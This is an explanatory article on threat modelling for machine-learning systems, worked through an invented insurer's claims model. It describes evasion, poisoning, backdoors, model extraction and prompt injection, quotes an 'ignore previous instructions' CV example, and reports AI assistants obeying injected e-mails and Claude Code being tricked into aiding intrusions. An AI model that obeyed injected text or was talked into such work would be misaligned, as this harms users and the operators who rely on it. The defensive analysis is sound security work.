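# Threat modelling for deployed machine learning systems: who gains from misbehaviour, how bad errors are, and when not to build

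## What a threat model of a machine learning system is

A threat model is a written account of what a system must protect, who might attack it, whom it might harm, how those attacks and harms could happen, and what its makers will do about each danger. Software engineers developed the practice for ordinary programs, in which people write every rule. Part of a machine learning system's behaviour comes instead from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model's outputs match many examples supplied by developers. Such a system can fail on an input that nobody has tampered with, and its developers may be unable to predict which inputs will make it fail.

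Researchers who study attacks on machine learning often use the term more narrowly, to mean their assumptions about an attacker. The threat model in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016), for example, ends with a statement of the adversary's goals. In *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, Shostack (2008) listed several other uses and declined to say which was correct. A developer deciding whether to release a product needs the broad sense, since an attacker is only one of the things that can hurt customers.

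### The four questions

Most threat modelling today follows four questions that Adam Shostack, a security consultant who earlier ran threat modelling at Microsoft, worked out between 2006 and 2014. The team first asks "What are we working on?" and describes the system, often with a diagram of how data moves through it. It then asks "What can go wrong?" and lists threats. The last two questions are "What are we going to do about it?" and "Did we do a good job?"

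Shostack (2024), in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, defends the exact wording of the framework's questions. He prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" can lead a team to reopen everything it has ever made. He asks what the team will do about a problem rather than how it will fix it, because the team may also accept a risk, transfer it to someone else or remove the feature that creates it. In one of his examples, a sign-up process collects pictures of identity documents that nobody uses again. Securing them is a large burden, so the team does better not to collect them.

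In the Threat Modeling Manifesto, fifteen practitioners, including Shostack, changed the last question to ask whether the job was "good enough", which suits organisations that are just starting. Shostack worries that teams will find it hard to define good enough. This concern applies more strongly to a learned system, because its makers must decide what error rate they can accept.

Suppose a car insurer uses a model to judge photographs of damage that customers upload, and the system pays or refuses claims below €2,000 without human review. Suppose also that it handles 200,000 claims a year, averaging €900 each, for a total of about €180 million. The insurer wants to protect its money and its honest customers, who lose if the system wrongly refuses their claims. The system could make a mistake because a claimant edits a photograph, or because an honest claimant takes one in the rain at night.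 The insurer could respond by lowering the €2,000 limit, sending a sample of small claims to staff, or having people decide every claim.

Microsoft practised threat modelling before any written method for it existed. *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), an internal document, set out the company's first formal method and introduced STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat whose initials form its name. According to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*, the document was the first work to give structure to the search for threats; until then, experts had mostly shared their conclusions. By 2008 Microsoft's engineers were following four steps (draw a diagram, list the threats, mitigate them, verify the result) that closely resemble the later questions. The table below follows a chart published by Shostack that pairs each threat with the security property it violates,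 and adds examples from the insurer's system.

| Threat | Property it violates | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A fraudster files a claim from a customer's account |
| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder changes a stored damage estimate before payment |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A claimant denies having sent a photograph, and no log proves otherwise |
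| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Customers' photographs and addresses leak |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of uploads stops the system from handling claims |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A claimant's account acquires a staff member's power to approve payments |

Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE* acknowledges that the categories overlap, since someone who gains extra privileges can then tamper with data. The claimant who edits a photograph is also hard to classify. Tampering seems the closest category, but he has altered only his own file, and he sends it through the channel the insurer provides for submitting photographs.

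### What changes when part of the system is learned

A reviewer can read the rules in a conventional program and find the branch that leads to a wrong payment. The insurer's model stores what it has learned about dents in a large set of numbers rather than in written rules, and reading those numbers does not reveal which photographs it will get wrong. Developers have to test it on examples and infer the rest. The same limit applies to defences. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its catalogue of attacks that widely used machine learning algorithms have no security proofs of the kind available in cryptography, and that many defences rest on the observation that they appear to work.

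Errors also occur without an attacker. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) catalogues both intentional and unintentional failures. The unintentional ones include differences between testing conditions and those of use, and common image defects such as tilt, zoom or noise. An insurer that trained its model on photographs from repair workshops could encounter both in the first week, when customers start sending pictures from car parks.

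A machine learning system may also give different outputs for the same input. This happens mainly with generative models, which produce text or images and usually choose at random among several likely continuations. Microsoft's guidance on threat modelling for AI therefore advises teams to reason about ranges of behaviour, including rare and severe outcomes. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine concludes that security staff can offer only statistical assurances about such systems. The insurer's image model will normally give the same file the same score if its parameters are fixed. But it may score two photographs of the same dent differently if they are taken from slightly different angles, so it can still seem inconsistent to a customer.

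Access controls protect machine learning systems less than they protect other software. Of the eleven intentional failures that Siva Kumar and colleagues listed, seven require no violation of access or authorisation in the usual technical sense. The attacker sends a query just as a legitimate user would.

How much of this is new is debatable. Microsoft's own older documents do not support the contrast it draws between AI and traditional threat modelling, which it says assumed complete mitigation and concentrated on motivated adversaries. Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", with an undesirable effect, and accepted that a team might reasonably leave some denial-of-service threats unaddressed. Shostack listed accepting risk as a possible response in 2008. Machine learning changes how much of the document covers residual risk, the risk that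 remains after the chosen defences are in place. This risk was once an item at the end and now takes up much of the document.

### Four basic attacks

*Evasion* means altering an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers put black and white stickers on road signs, causing a sign-recognition model to misclassify them. At the insurer, evasion would mean editing a photograph so that the model reports damage on an undamaged door.

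*Data poisoning* happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a medical dataset for predicting a patient's dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Adding malicious samples at a rate of 8% changed the dose by about 75% for half of the patients. The insurer is exposed if it retrains its model on past claims, because fraudsters wrote some of them.

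In *model extraction*, which Siva Kumar and colleagues call model stealing, the attacker sends many queries and uses the answers to reconstruct the model or learn how it works. They report that researchers recovered a credit-risk model on the commercial service BigML within ten minutes, using 1,150 queries. A stolen model can also help with evasion. NIST explains that attackers can prepare an evasion on one model and then use it against another, so a fraudster with a good copy could test edited photographs in private.

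In *prompt injection*, an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. A plain image classifier, such as the insurer's, does not follow written instructions. If the insurer replaced it with a model that handles images and language together, a handwritten note on the bonnet might be enough to manipulate it.

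### Why a language model has no boundary between instructions and data

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an attack on databases that security staff have known about for nearly thirty years. Programs use a language called SQL to give commands to a database. If a website pastes a visitor's text directly into a command, a visitor who types SQL can make the database run it. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with blanks and supplies the visitor's text separately as values for them. The database then treats that text as data, whatever it contains.

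A language model has no equivalent second channel. It receives one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and calculates from the whole sequence which token is likely to come next. That sequence contains the operator's instructions, the candidate's CV and any labels marking which is which. Training can make a model give more weight to the labelled instructions, but nothing in the calculation guarantees that it will ignore a command in the CV.

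Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, turned this into something measurable. Take a model *g* that receives an instruction *s* and data *d*, and add a probe *x*, which is a small unrelated request. The separation score compares the model's behaviour when the probe sits in the data with its behaviour when the probe sits in the instruction:

sep(*g*) = E [ D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) ) ]

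Here D measures the difference between two output distributions, and E is the average over many cases. A model that simply joins instruction and data into one text behaves the same both ways and scores zero.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly for a real model, so the researchers looked for telltale words in the model's answers. In one case, the model is asked to judge the sentiment of a sentence about a product launch, and the probe asks for the name of a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has obeyed the probe. The practical score is the share of cases in which the model does not answer the probe when it is given as data, counting only cases in which the model answers the same probe when it is given as an instruction.

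Nine models scored between 13% and 73% on 9,160 such cases. A carefully written prompt raised GPT-4's score from 21% to 95%, but GPT-4 still obeyed hundreds of probes, and it had also helped to generate the test. Further training raised the average score of the seven models other than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to about 95%, but it also reduced the share of probes they carried out when they were supposed to, from 68% to 50%. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform, although current models still take their input as a single sequence of tokens.

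Some researchers are trying to build the missing boundary between instructions and data into the model itself. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a design that rotates the numerical vectors representing data tokens, so that they differ from instruction tokens from the model's first layer onward. Models with this change separated the two better, even without training aimed at safety, but they do not guarantee separation the way a parameterised query does. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still treats stronger separation as a direction for research, and finds that delimiters and role labels do not provide a hard security boundary. Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, called the problem unsolved at a conference, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026).

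David C instead suggests comparing the model to a "confused deputy", a component that an outsider tricks into using its powers on his behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models inherently confusable. He advises designers to limit what the model can do and, if the remaining risk is intolerable, to consider whether a language model suits the task at all. His claim that full mitigation may never come is a judgement, and Zverev and colleagues themselves point out that experiments cannot prove separation impossible. Either way, the team has to assume that some injections will succeed and work out what each could cause.

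### Deliberate attack and honest mistake

The missing boundary can cause harm even without an attacker. Zverev and colleagues set up a simulated e-mail assistant, told it never to obey requests found in e-mails, and asked it for a summary. One e-mail was a friendly note from a colleague about a team event that asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the assistant sent it.

To work out what can go wrong, a developer therefore has to consider who would gain if the system misbehaved and how they could cause it, as well as how much harm each honest mistake would do. These questions need different evidence. A developer can estimate the rate of mistakes by testing the model on ordinary photographs, as long as later photographs resemble them. That rate is a poor guide to attacks, because an attacker does not pick photographs at random. Suppose the insurer's model misjudges one honest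 claim in 10,000 (another invented figure), or about twenty a year. A fraudster who discovers what causes one of those mistakes can reproduce it every week.

Specialists have each tended to pursue one line of inquiry. NIST excludes plain inaccuracy from its catalogue. Engineers who certify safety-critical systems are used to a wider view, and the *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) treats both unfamiliar operating conditions and adversarial inputs as faults that a system must withstand.

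The insurer uses both inquiries to make one decision, which is whether to release, change or withhold the system. A €900 payment for damage that does not exist costs the insurer €900 whether fraud or error caused it. Fixing one problem can also worsen the other. NIST reports that adversarial training, in which developers add correctly labelled attack examples to the training data, can lower a model's accuracy. Similarly, a stricter check for edited photographs may turn away honest customers with poor cameras. To decide how strict to be, the insurer therefore needs estimates of both fraud and error, though practitioners dispute whether to combine them by multiplying likelihood by severity.

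## Describing the system and who can influence it

To estimate fraud or error, a team needs to know what reaches the model, who supplied it and what happens because of the model's answer. Teams often record this in a data flow diagram. According to *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026), some recent methods also represent pre-trained models and prompts explicitly.

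### Drawing the system as it runs

*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) sets out the usual symbols for a data-flow diagram. A rectangle stands for an outside party such as a customer, a circle for a process, two parallel lines for stored data and an arrow for a data flow. A dashed line marks a trust boundary, beyond which users and processes have more rights, such as writing data or running software. The paper includes the right to intervene among these rights, so a dashed line can also separate a model from the employee who may overrule it.

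A diagram of a learned system has to include the stages before the product exists. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) lists eight roles between raw data and finished service: the owners of data, the firm that processes it, the suppliers of code, the suppliers of ready-made models, the trainer, the model's owner, the company that runs the model and the client who queries it. Each can tamper with something different. A data owner can plant bad examples, and the author of a software library can add malicious code. The supplier of a ready-made model can hide a *backdoor* in it, which makes the model produce an output the attacker chose when the input contains a certain pattern and behave normally otherwise.

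The insurer's drawing might begin with photographs from past claims and the amounts paid on them. These details, like the figures, are invented. An outside firm marks the damage on each photograph, and engineers use the results to adapt an image model downloaded from a public site. A claimant uploads a photograph through the app, the model estimates the repair cost, and a short rule-based program pays the claim, refuses it or passes it to staff. Another arrow, which is easy to forget, runs from settled claims back to the training data.

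Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to draw the system as it operates, not as simplified in design documents. Teams should find out how people use the system, which outside data it takes in, and under what assumptions. They should also find out which actions need a person's approval and how the system enforces this. Microsoft adds that many teams see more failures in the gaps between components than at the obvious boundaries, but gives no data to support this.

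The insurer's €2,000 limit could hide such a gap. If the rules use the amount on the claim form, the claimant decides whether anyone reviews his claim, and he can split €3,000 of damage into two claims of €1,500.

### Assets and forbidden actions

The team also writes down the assets that the system must not damage. Microsoft lists five common ones: users' safety, their trust in the outputs, the privacy and security of sensitive data, the integrity of instructions and contextual data, and the integrity of the system's actions and their effects.

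Most of these are easy to identify at the insurer. Safety is at stake when a photograph shows bent suspension and the model prices it as a scratch, because the driver may take the money and keep driving the damaged car. Trust depends on customers believing that refusals are correct. The sensitive data include number plates and home addresses, and the actions are payments and refusals. The closest equivalent to instructions is the rules' settings, especially the €2,000 limit.

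Microsoft's list omits the model itself. *From Models to Services* (2026), which covers models that a company hosts for customers, lists six classes of asset, including the model's weights (the numbers it has learned), the training data, and the computing capacity and billing that an attacker could abuse. It does not list users' safety, so a team is better off combining the two lists.

Microsoft also tells teams to ask "What actions should this system never take?", since some risks are unacceptable whatever the benefit. The answers are most useful when an ordinary program can check them. A program can't check "Never pay a fraudulent claim", because nobody can tell at the moment of payment whether a claim is fraudulent. The insurer could instead require that the system never pays more than €2,000 without a person's approval, never pays into a bank account that was changed after the accident,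 and never pays out more than €1 million in a day. Claims worth about €490,000 arrive on an average day, so the last rule would seldom block legitimate payments, although a hailstorm might trigger it. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) gives a similar rule for a shopping assistant, which blocks any purchase above $500 and requires the user to confirm one between $100 and $500.

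### Grading each input by outside control

Outsiders have more control over some inputs than others. A claimant has complete control of the photograph he uploads. He chooses the car, the angle and the light, and he can edit the file afterwards, including the time stored by the camera. The time the insurer's server received the file is much harder to falsify. He can choose when to send it, but he cannot make the server record an earlier time without breaking into it. If a system reads web pages, anyone who can publish or edit a page controls its wording, even if they are not a customer and have no account.

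Microsoft recommends treating every boundary where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default. Anyone who wants a lower risk rating has to show what restricts outsiders at that boundary.

Some teams instead assign trust levels to whole zones of a system. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) does this for a system in which a language model helps security staff sort alerts. It classes raw logs and outside threat reports as untrusted, the program that turns them into structured alerts as semi-trusted, and the language model as "trusted but vulnerable". The weakness is that an alert in a semi-trusted zone may still contain words that an attacker typed, such as a user name.

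*Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) has a similar difficulty. Its worked case, a healthcare assistant, has eight zones. The analysis treats every flow between zones as a possible attack path and assumes that flows inside a zone are secure. This keeps the work manageable but can hide data poisoning. When the insurer copies a claimant's photograph from its claims archive to its training data, the file never leaves the company, but the claimant chose what the photograph shows. The data should therefore keep their grade wherever they go.

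The arrow back to the training data shows that claimants can also influence later training, perhaps more than the insurer intended. NIST distinguishes control over training examples from control over their labels, which are the answers the model is trained to give. If the system pays a false claim without review and the insurer later trains on it, the fraudster has supplied the photograph and, in effect, the label. NIST also notes that planting a backdoor through data requires control of both training data and later inputs, and a claimant who files repeatedly has some control over both.

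The table below applies this step to the insurer's main inputs.

| Input | Who controls it | How freely an outsider can change it | What it can trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Claimant | Completely | Payment or refusal; later, a training example |
| Time stored in the photograph file | Claimant | Completely | Acceptance that the damage happened while the policy was in force |
| Time of arrival | Insurer's server | Only by choosing when to send | Refusal of a late claim |
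| Amount on the form | Claimant | Completely | Whether staff see the claim |
| Bank details | Whoever is logged in to the account | Completely, once logged in | Where the money goes |
| Past claims used for training | Earlier claimants and the firm that marks damage | Gradually, by filing claims | Every later estimate |
| Downloaded image model | Its publisher | Only by being, or breaking into, the publisher | Every later estimate; possibly code on the insurer's servers |

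The last entry is included because model files in a common Python format can run arbitrary code when a program loads them, as nccdavid (2024) warns in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, published by the security consultancy NCC Group.

### What the attacker knows and what feedback he gets

Control over an input is of limited use to an attacker who cannot work out how to change it. For evasion, the task has a standard mathematical form. Let *x* be a photograph, *f* the model, *ŷ* the answer the attacker wants and *δ* his alteration. He looks for a *δ* such that

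*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *ŷ*, with ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*

Here ‖*δ*‖ measures the size of the alteration and *ε* is the largest size he can risk. Researchers usually keep *ε* small so that the change does not arouse suspicion. The insurer's claimant can make larger changes, because nobody looks at photographs for claims below €2,000.

How the attacker searches for *δ* depends on his access. If he has the model's parameters (a *white-box* attack), he can calculate directly which changes to the pixels will move the answer towards the one he wants. If he doesn't have them (a *black-box* attack) but the system returns scores, he can estimate this by making small changes and seeing how the scores respond. If he sees only decisions, he can start from an image that already gets the answer he wants and alter it step by step towards the one he means to send, keeping only changes that leave the answer the same. If he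 cannot query the system at all, he has to rely on a substitute model.

*Grey-box* knowledge lies between these extremes, but authors use the term differently. For Duddu and colleagues, a grey-box attacker knows the model's design and training settings but not its parameters, while NIST also includes attackers who know the parameters but not the training data. A threat model is clearer if it states what the attacker knows instead of using a label such as "grey-box".

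Hiding the scores may help less than a developer expects. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers and found only one designed for systems that return scores for just the most likely answers, although many commercial services work that way. They built a stronger attack for this setting and allowed it up to 100,000 queries. It outperformed the existing attack, but lost in most of the comparison to an older method that used only the system's decisions. An attacker can always ignore the scores, so this result reflects how immature the score-based methods were in 2023, but it also shows that returning only decisions does not make a system safe.

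The number of attempts an attacker can make may matter more. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically succeed in fewer than 1,000 queries. If every query to the insurer's model is a real claim, a fraudster will attract attention long before making that many. But suppose the app shows an estimated payment in advance, so that honest customers can decide whether to file a claim. A fraudster can then test one edited photograph after another without filing anything, and the estimate in euros gives him a detailed score for each. Limiting the number of previews would take away much of this advantage.

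Duddu and colleagues put the minimum for evasion at a single query that returns only a decision. Attacks that make no queries usually use a public model as a substitute for the target, and Suya and colleagues found only one that succeeded with neither such a model nor data resembling the target's. The insurer adapted a public model, so a fraudster who guesses which one has a good substitute to start from.

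Attackers can also share what they learn. Duddu and colleagues tested an attack that infers the make-up of a model's training data, in this case whether 45% or 55% of the people in a set of celebrity photographs were men. The attack was right 70% of the time on average, with wide variation between the five runs, when it used substitute models that the attacker had trained independently. Accuracy rose to 98% or more when the substitutes were copied from the target model by querying it. Assessing each attacker separately may therefore underestimate what several of them know together.

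### What changes for agents

An *agent* is a language model that can act through tools, for instance by sending mail or making payments. The insurer's classifier leads to a handful of outcomes, which can be listed in the last column of the table. An agent chooses its next tool during the task, so one e-mail might trigger any action its tools allow.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) analyses attacks in terms of sources and sinks. An attack needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In an example that outside researchers reported in 2025, the source was an e-mail about restructuring materials that instructed ChatGPT to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a supposed compliance system. In tests with one particular user request, the attack worked half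 the time. Lecture slides from UT Austin apply the same analysis to EchoLeak, in which a single e-mail made Microsoft Copilot send out files. Reviewers can use this method to list the pairs of sources and sinks to check. An agent with five outside sources and four dangerous tools has twenty such pairs.

A team may want to draw a dashed line inside the prompt, between the operator's instructions and outside text. *From Models to Services* includes that line among its five trust boundaries, although current models cannot enforce it. nccdavid goes further and advises designers to treat the model itself as a potential attacker and to assume that whoever supplies its input can reach everything the model can. This is a sound assumption for the drawing, which shows possible paths so that the team can assess their likelihood later, but it exaggerates the danger from a model that refuses most injected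 commands.

Díaz and colleagues trace these paths through an agent stage by stage. The model makes a plan, calls a tool, reads the result and revises the plan, and each round can introduce hostile text or a new mistake. The step that displays the answer also belongs in the diagram, because an image address hidden in the answer can carry private data to an attacker when the browser fetches the image.

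If a system has stored memory, a bad input can affect later tasks. For example, the insurer might add an assistant that reads claimants' e-mails, saves notes and requests payments. If one e-mail contains the sentence "this repair shop's invoices need no checking", the assistant could save it as a fact. Months later, the assistant could retrieve the note while handling someone else's claim and request payment on a false invoice, even though nothing in that claim looks suspicious. Díaz and colleagues therefore call for strict separation between different users' memories, and suggest asking what stops a stored injection from causing lasting harm.

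They group the results under two risks, "rogue actions" and the disclosure of sensitive data. Either can happen without an attacker, as when a user asks an agent to "email Mike" and it picks the wrong Mike. The possible damage grows with the agent's tools and permissions, so limiting them is an important defence.

Shostack reviewed Google's paper as a threat model in *Google's approach to AI Agents*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. The paper is not labelled a threat model, but he finds the main components there and considers it a useful template to which developers can add their own product's threats and defences. It can also help buyers judge whether Google's agents meet their security needs. He would like the paper to be clearer about who must do what. For example, the passage on testing seems to him to describe mostly work for Google's customers, yet it ends with Google's own programme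 for outside security researchers.

Shostack's other objection concerns "alignment", which Díaz and colleagues define as agent actions that reasonably match the user's intent. He asks whose interests count if the travel company Expedia uses Google's Gemini model to buy him a ticket, and points out that Google DeepMind has elsewhere defined the term by the developer's intent or by society's goals. The insurer would face this problem from the start, because the assistant's user is the claimant, who wants the insurer to pay. The insurer has to state in its threat model whose instructions the assistant should follow, and on which matters, before anyone can decide what counts as misbehaviour.

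## Finding out who would gain if the system misbehaved

Once the insurer knows which inputs outsiders can change, it should also ask whether anyone has a reason to change them. Google's *Responsible AI 实践*, a page of recommended practices in Chinese and English, advises developers to consider whether anyone "would have an incentive to make the system misbehave". Its example is an app that organises a user's own photographs. Users could easily alter a picture so that the app files it in the wrong album, but they have little reason to, because they would only disorganise their own collection.

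A spam filter does a similar job, but the messages it sorts come from strangers who earn money when an advertisement reaches an inbox and who can send millions of messages. These senders have a strong incentive to beat the filter, but Google names spam filtering as an application in which current defences can succeed, even though machine learning is generally hard to defend.

The incentive to make a system misbehave depends on how people use its output as well as on the model. Suppose the insurer began to accept the photo app's albums as evidence of when a car was damaged. Some users could then gain several hundred euros by getting a picture filed under the wrong month, even though nobody had changed the app. A team should therefore reconsider who would gain from misbehaviour whenever someone finds a new use for the output.

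### Working through the outputs

The team lists every output the system can give. For each one, it asks who would benefit from an error, in which direction and by how much, and whether that party can affect an input. The gain is the difference between what the party receives and what the correct output would have given them. For example, a claimant with €700 of real damage who receives €900 has gained €200.

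The table below does this for the insurer. As elsewhere in the example, the amounts are invented.

| Wrong output | Who is better off | Gain per claim | How they could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment for damage that does not exist | The claimant | Up to €2,000 | Editing the photograph |
| Estimate that is too high | The claimant, or a repair shop that gets the work | Perhaps €200 | Choosing the angle and light, or including old damage |
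| Payment to the wrong account | A thief who has logged in as the customer | Up to €2,000 | Changing the bank details |
| Refusal of a valid claim | The insurer, and perhaps a competitor | About €900 to the insurer | The insurer sets the rules; a competitor has no direct route |
| Claims sent to staff unnecessarily | Anyone who wants the service to be slow | No direct payment | Filing many odd claims |

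The direction of an error affects who gains from it, but a developer's test results may hide it. A damage estimate that is 50% too low is as wrong as one that is 50% too high, but a claimant wants only the overestimate. If the insurer's engineers report a single error rate, nobody can tell from it how many of the errors a claimant would have reason to cause.

Wrong refusals are awkward because the insurer, which owns the system, gains from them. If it wrongly refused 1% of its 200,000 claims, it would keep about €1.8 million a year that belongs to its customers. This can happen without an attack, and some customers will give up rather than argue over a small sum. The people writing the threat model also work for the insurer, so it would be sensible to have someone outside the team check a sample of refusals.

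A party with a strong motive but no access to an input can rank lower on the list, but it should stay on it. A competitor cannot alter a customer's photograph, but it could pay someone who files claims or who labels damage for the training data.

The procedure so far covers only wrong answers, but some people gain from right ones. Microsoft suggests asking who the adversary is, what they want to achieve, and how the system could help them, whether or not its makers intended it to. A fraudster who tests photographs on the payment preview needs it to be accurate, and someone who copies the insurer's model also wants correct answers.

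### The kinds of people on the list

People whom a system judges have a reason to influence it, and often a good opportunity, since they supply the evidence. David C's example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in his CV is hypothetical, but some researchers have done much the same thing. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported in July 2025 that 17 papers posted online contained hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise them. A person in this position needs to succeed only once and may not think of it as an attack. But his name is on the document, so he risks his reputation if someone notices.

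Fraudsters do the same thing repeatedly, as a business. According to Chinese press reports in 2021, prosecutors in Shanghai accused two people of buying photographs of faces, animating them to get past the face check on a tax system, and issuing false invoices worth about 500 million yuan. The insurer's equivalent is a ring that files claims through many customers' accounts.

A competitor may want to copy the system or want customers to lose faith in it. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own. The accusation comes from an interested party, but the motive is clear enough, because copying answers is cheaper than paying people to write them. A rival insurer could avoid years of marking damage by collecting the first insurer's estimates.

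Vandals make a system misbehave for amusement or to embarrass a large company, and they get no money from it. Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users spent a few minutes each provoking it into posting racist and abusive messages. A car insurer's claims system is a less entertaining target than a public chatbot, though a screenshot of it paying for damage to a toy car might spread widely.

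Insiders may have any of these motives, and they already have access that outsiders would have to gain. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model. The insurer's list of insiders should include the outside firm that marks damage on old photographs. A single badly paid worker there could mislabel photographs so the model learns that a particular kind of scratch requires a new door.

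States want intelligence, influence or disruption, and can spend far more on one target than it would be worth to a thief. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had tricked its coding assistant, Claude Code, into helping with attempted break-ins at about thirty organisations. The group had told the model that the work was defensive testing. Even the insurer's archive of car damage claims could interest an intelligence service looking for a particular official, because it holds names, addresses, number plates and pictures of where people park.

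Some outsiders attack the user through the system. The Hacker News (2025) reported that attackers can use an e-mail, a document or a calendar invitation to trick an AI system into sending out a user's private data. The e-mail attacks on ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot described earlier were of this type, although they were demonstrations by security researchers, who did not profit from any victim. At the insurer, the planned e-mail assistant would be the most likely target.

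Large companies already plan for a range of attackers like this. Google has a red team, a group of its own hackers who imitate adversaries including states, well-known groups of persistent intruders, and hacktivists, who attack for a political cause. A small insurer cannot rehearse attacks by every kind of adversary, but it can ask what each would gain by succeeding, what each would lose by failing, and how often an attempt would work.

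### What one attempt is worth

Those quantities fit together in a short formula. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, describe a game between someone who runs a classifier and someone who alters inputs to fool it. The attacker's expected payoff from one attempt, which is the average he would earn over many similar attempts, is

payoff = −*c* − *L*(1 − *p*) + *R* *p*

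Here *c* is the running cost of each attempt, successful or not, *L* is the penalty if it fails, *R* is the reward if it succeeds, and *p* is the success rate.

Take a fraudster who edits a photograph to show a dent that does not exist. Suppose the editing costs him €5 in software and time. He claims €900 and keeps €600, after giving the rest to the customer whose account he uses. Suppose also that 40% of his attempts succeed, and that each failure costs him €200. His payoff is

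−5 − (200 × 0.6) + (600 × 0.4) = −5 − 120 + 240 = €115

The €200 is an average. Most failed claims may end in a refusal, which costs him nothing, while one in ten leads to an investigation that costs him €2,000 in lawyers and lost accounts. Samsinger and colleagues also count it as a penalty when the defender learns something from a failed attack that makes the next one easier to catch.

The same formula shows how good an attack must be before it is worth trying. Setting the payoff to zero and solving for the success rate gives

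break-even success rate = (*c* + *L*) / (*R* + *L*) = 205 / 800 ≈ 26%

The fraudster loses money on average if fewer than about 26% of attempts succeed. Above that rate, each extra percentage point is worth €8 per attempt, because one more attempt in every hundred becomes a success worth €600 instead of a failure costing €200.

Samsinger and colleagues expect the break-even rate to be close to zero in practice. They wrote that most crimes of this type went unpunished, for lack of laws, enforcement and forensic tools, and that the reward usually far exceeds the running cost. They conclude that every rational adversary will then attack if there is even a slight chance of success. With no penalty, the insurer's fraudster would break even at less than 1%. But the assumption that attackers usually go unpunished suits a stranger who sends queries from an anonymous account better than an insurance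 claimant, who has to give a policy number and a bank account to collect the money.

The success rate also needs care, because in their model an attack succeeds whenever the classifier gets the altered input wrong. Suppose the insurer's classifier misjudges 60% of edited photographs, but underestimates the damage in a third of those cases. Only 40% of the edits then help the fraudster. Using 60% in the formula would give a payoff of €275, more than twice the true figure.

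### Choosing among several attacks

A fraudster usually has more than one trick. In *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection Against Rational Attackers*, Khodabakhsh and Akhtar (2021) study systems that check whether a face is real, and define a rational attacker as one who knows the payoff of each option and chooses the highest. Their payoff formula is the same as the one above, but uses the chance of detection instead of the chance of success. The attacker can also choose not to attack if every option would lose him money.

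This changes how a developer should read test results. Suppose the insurer has a detector that catches 95% of nine kinds of edit and 40% of the tenth. Its average is almost 90%, but a fraudster who knows about the tenth kind will use only that, and 60% of his claims will get through. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar therefore want developers to improve the lowest detection rate rather than the average. They also point out that the attacker may have methods the developer has never seen. In a public competition organised by Facebook, the best program for detecting faked videos caught only 65% of those made with unfamiliar techniques.

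To keep the problem manageable, Khodabakhsh and Akhtar treat every attack as free, so their attacker always picks the one least likely to be detected. An attacker who has to pay may choose differently. Suppose the insurer's fraudster could hire a specialist for €100 per photograph and raise his success rate from 40% to 50%. His payoff would be −100 − 100 + 300 = €100, which is €15 less than he makes with the cheap edit. The insurer would therefore see mostly cheap edits, even though the expensive ones succeed more often. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar accept that cheap attacks should be more common and that a defender would benefit from considering cost, but measuring the cost of each attack was outside the scope of their study.

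Khodabakhsh and Akhtar also suggest sorting attackers by budget and identifying the best attack available to each group. The insurer could separate a claimant with a phone from a ring that can pay a programmer. If it could estimate how many attackers belong to each group, it could average over the groups, though the researchers note that such statistics are often unavailable. Until the insurer has them, the cautious assumption is that everyone in a group can use any attack that any member could afford.

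### Fixed costs and scale

Some costs come before the first attempt. Samsinger and colleagues list finding out about the target, stealing the model or training a substitute, buying equipment and paying skilled people. If these fixed costs are *F* and the attacker makes *n* attempts, his total is

total = −*F* + *n* × (payoff per attempt)

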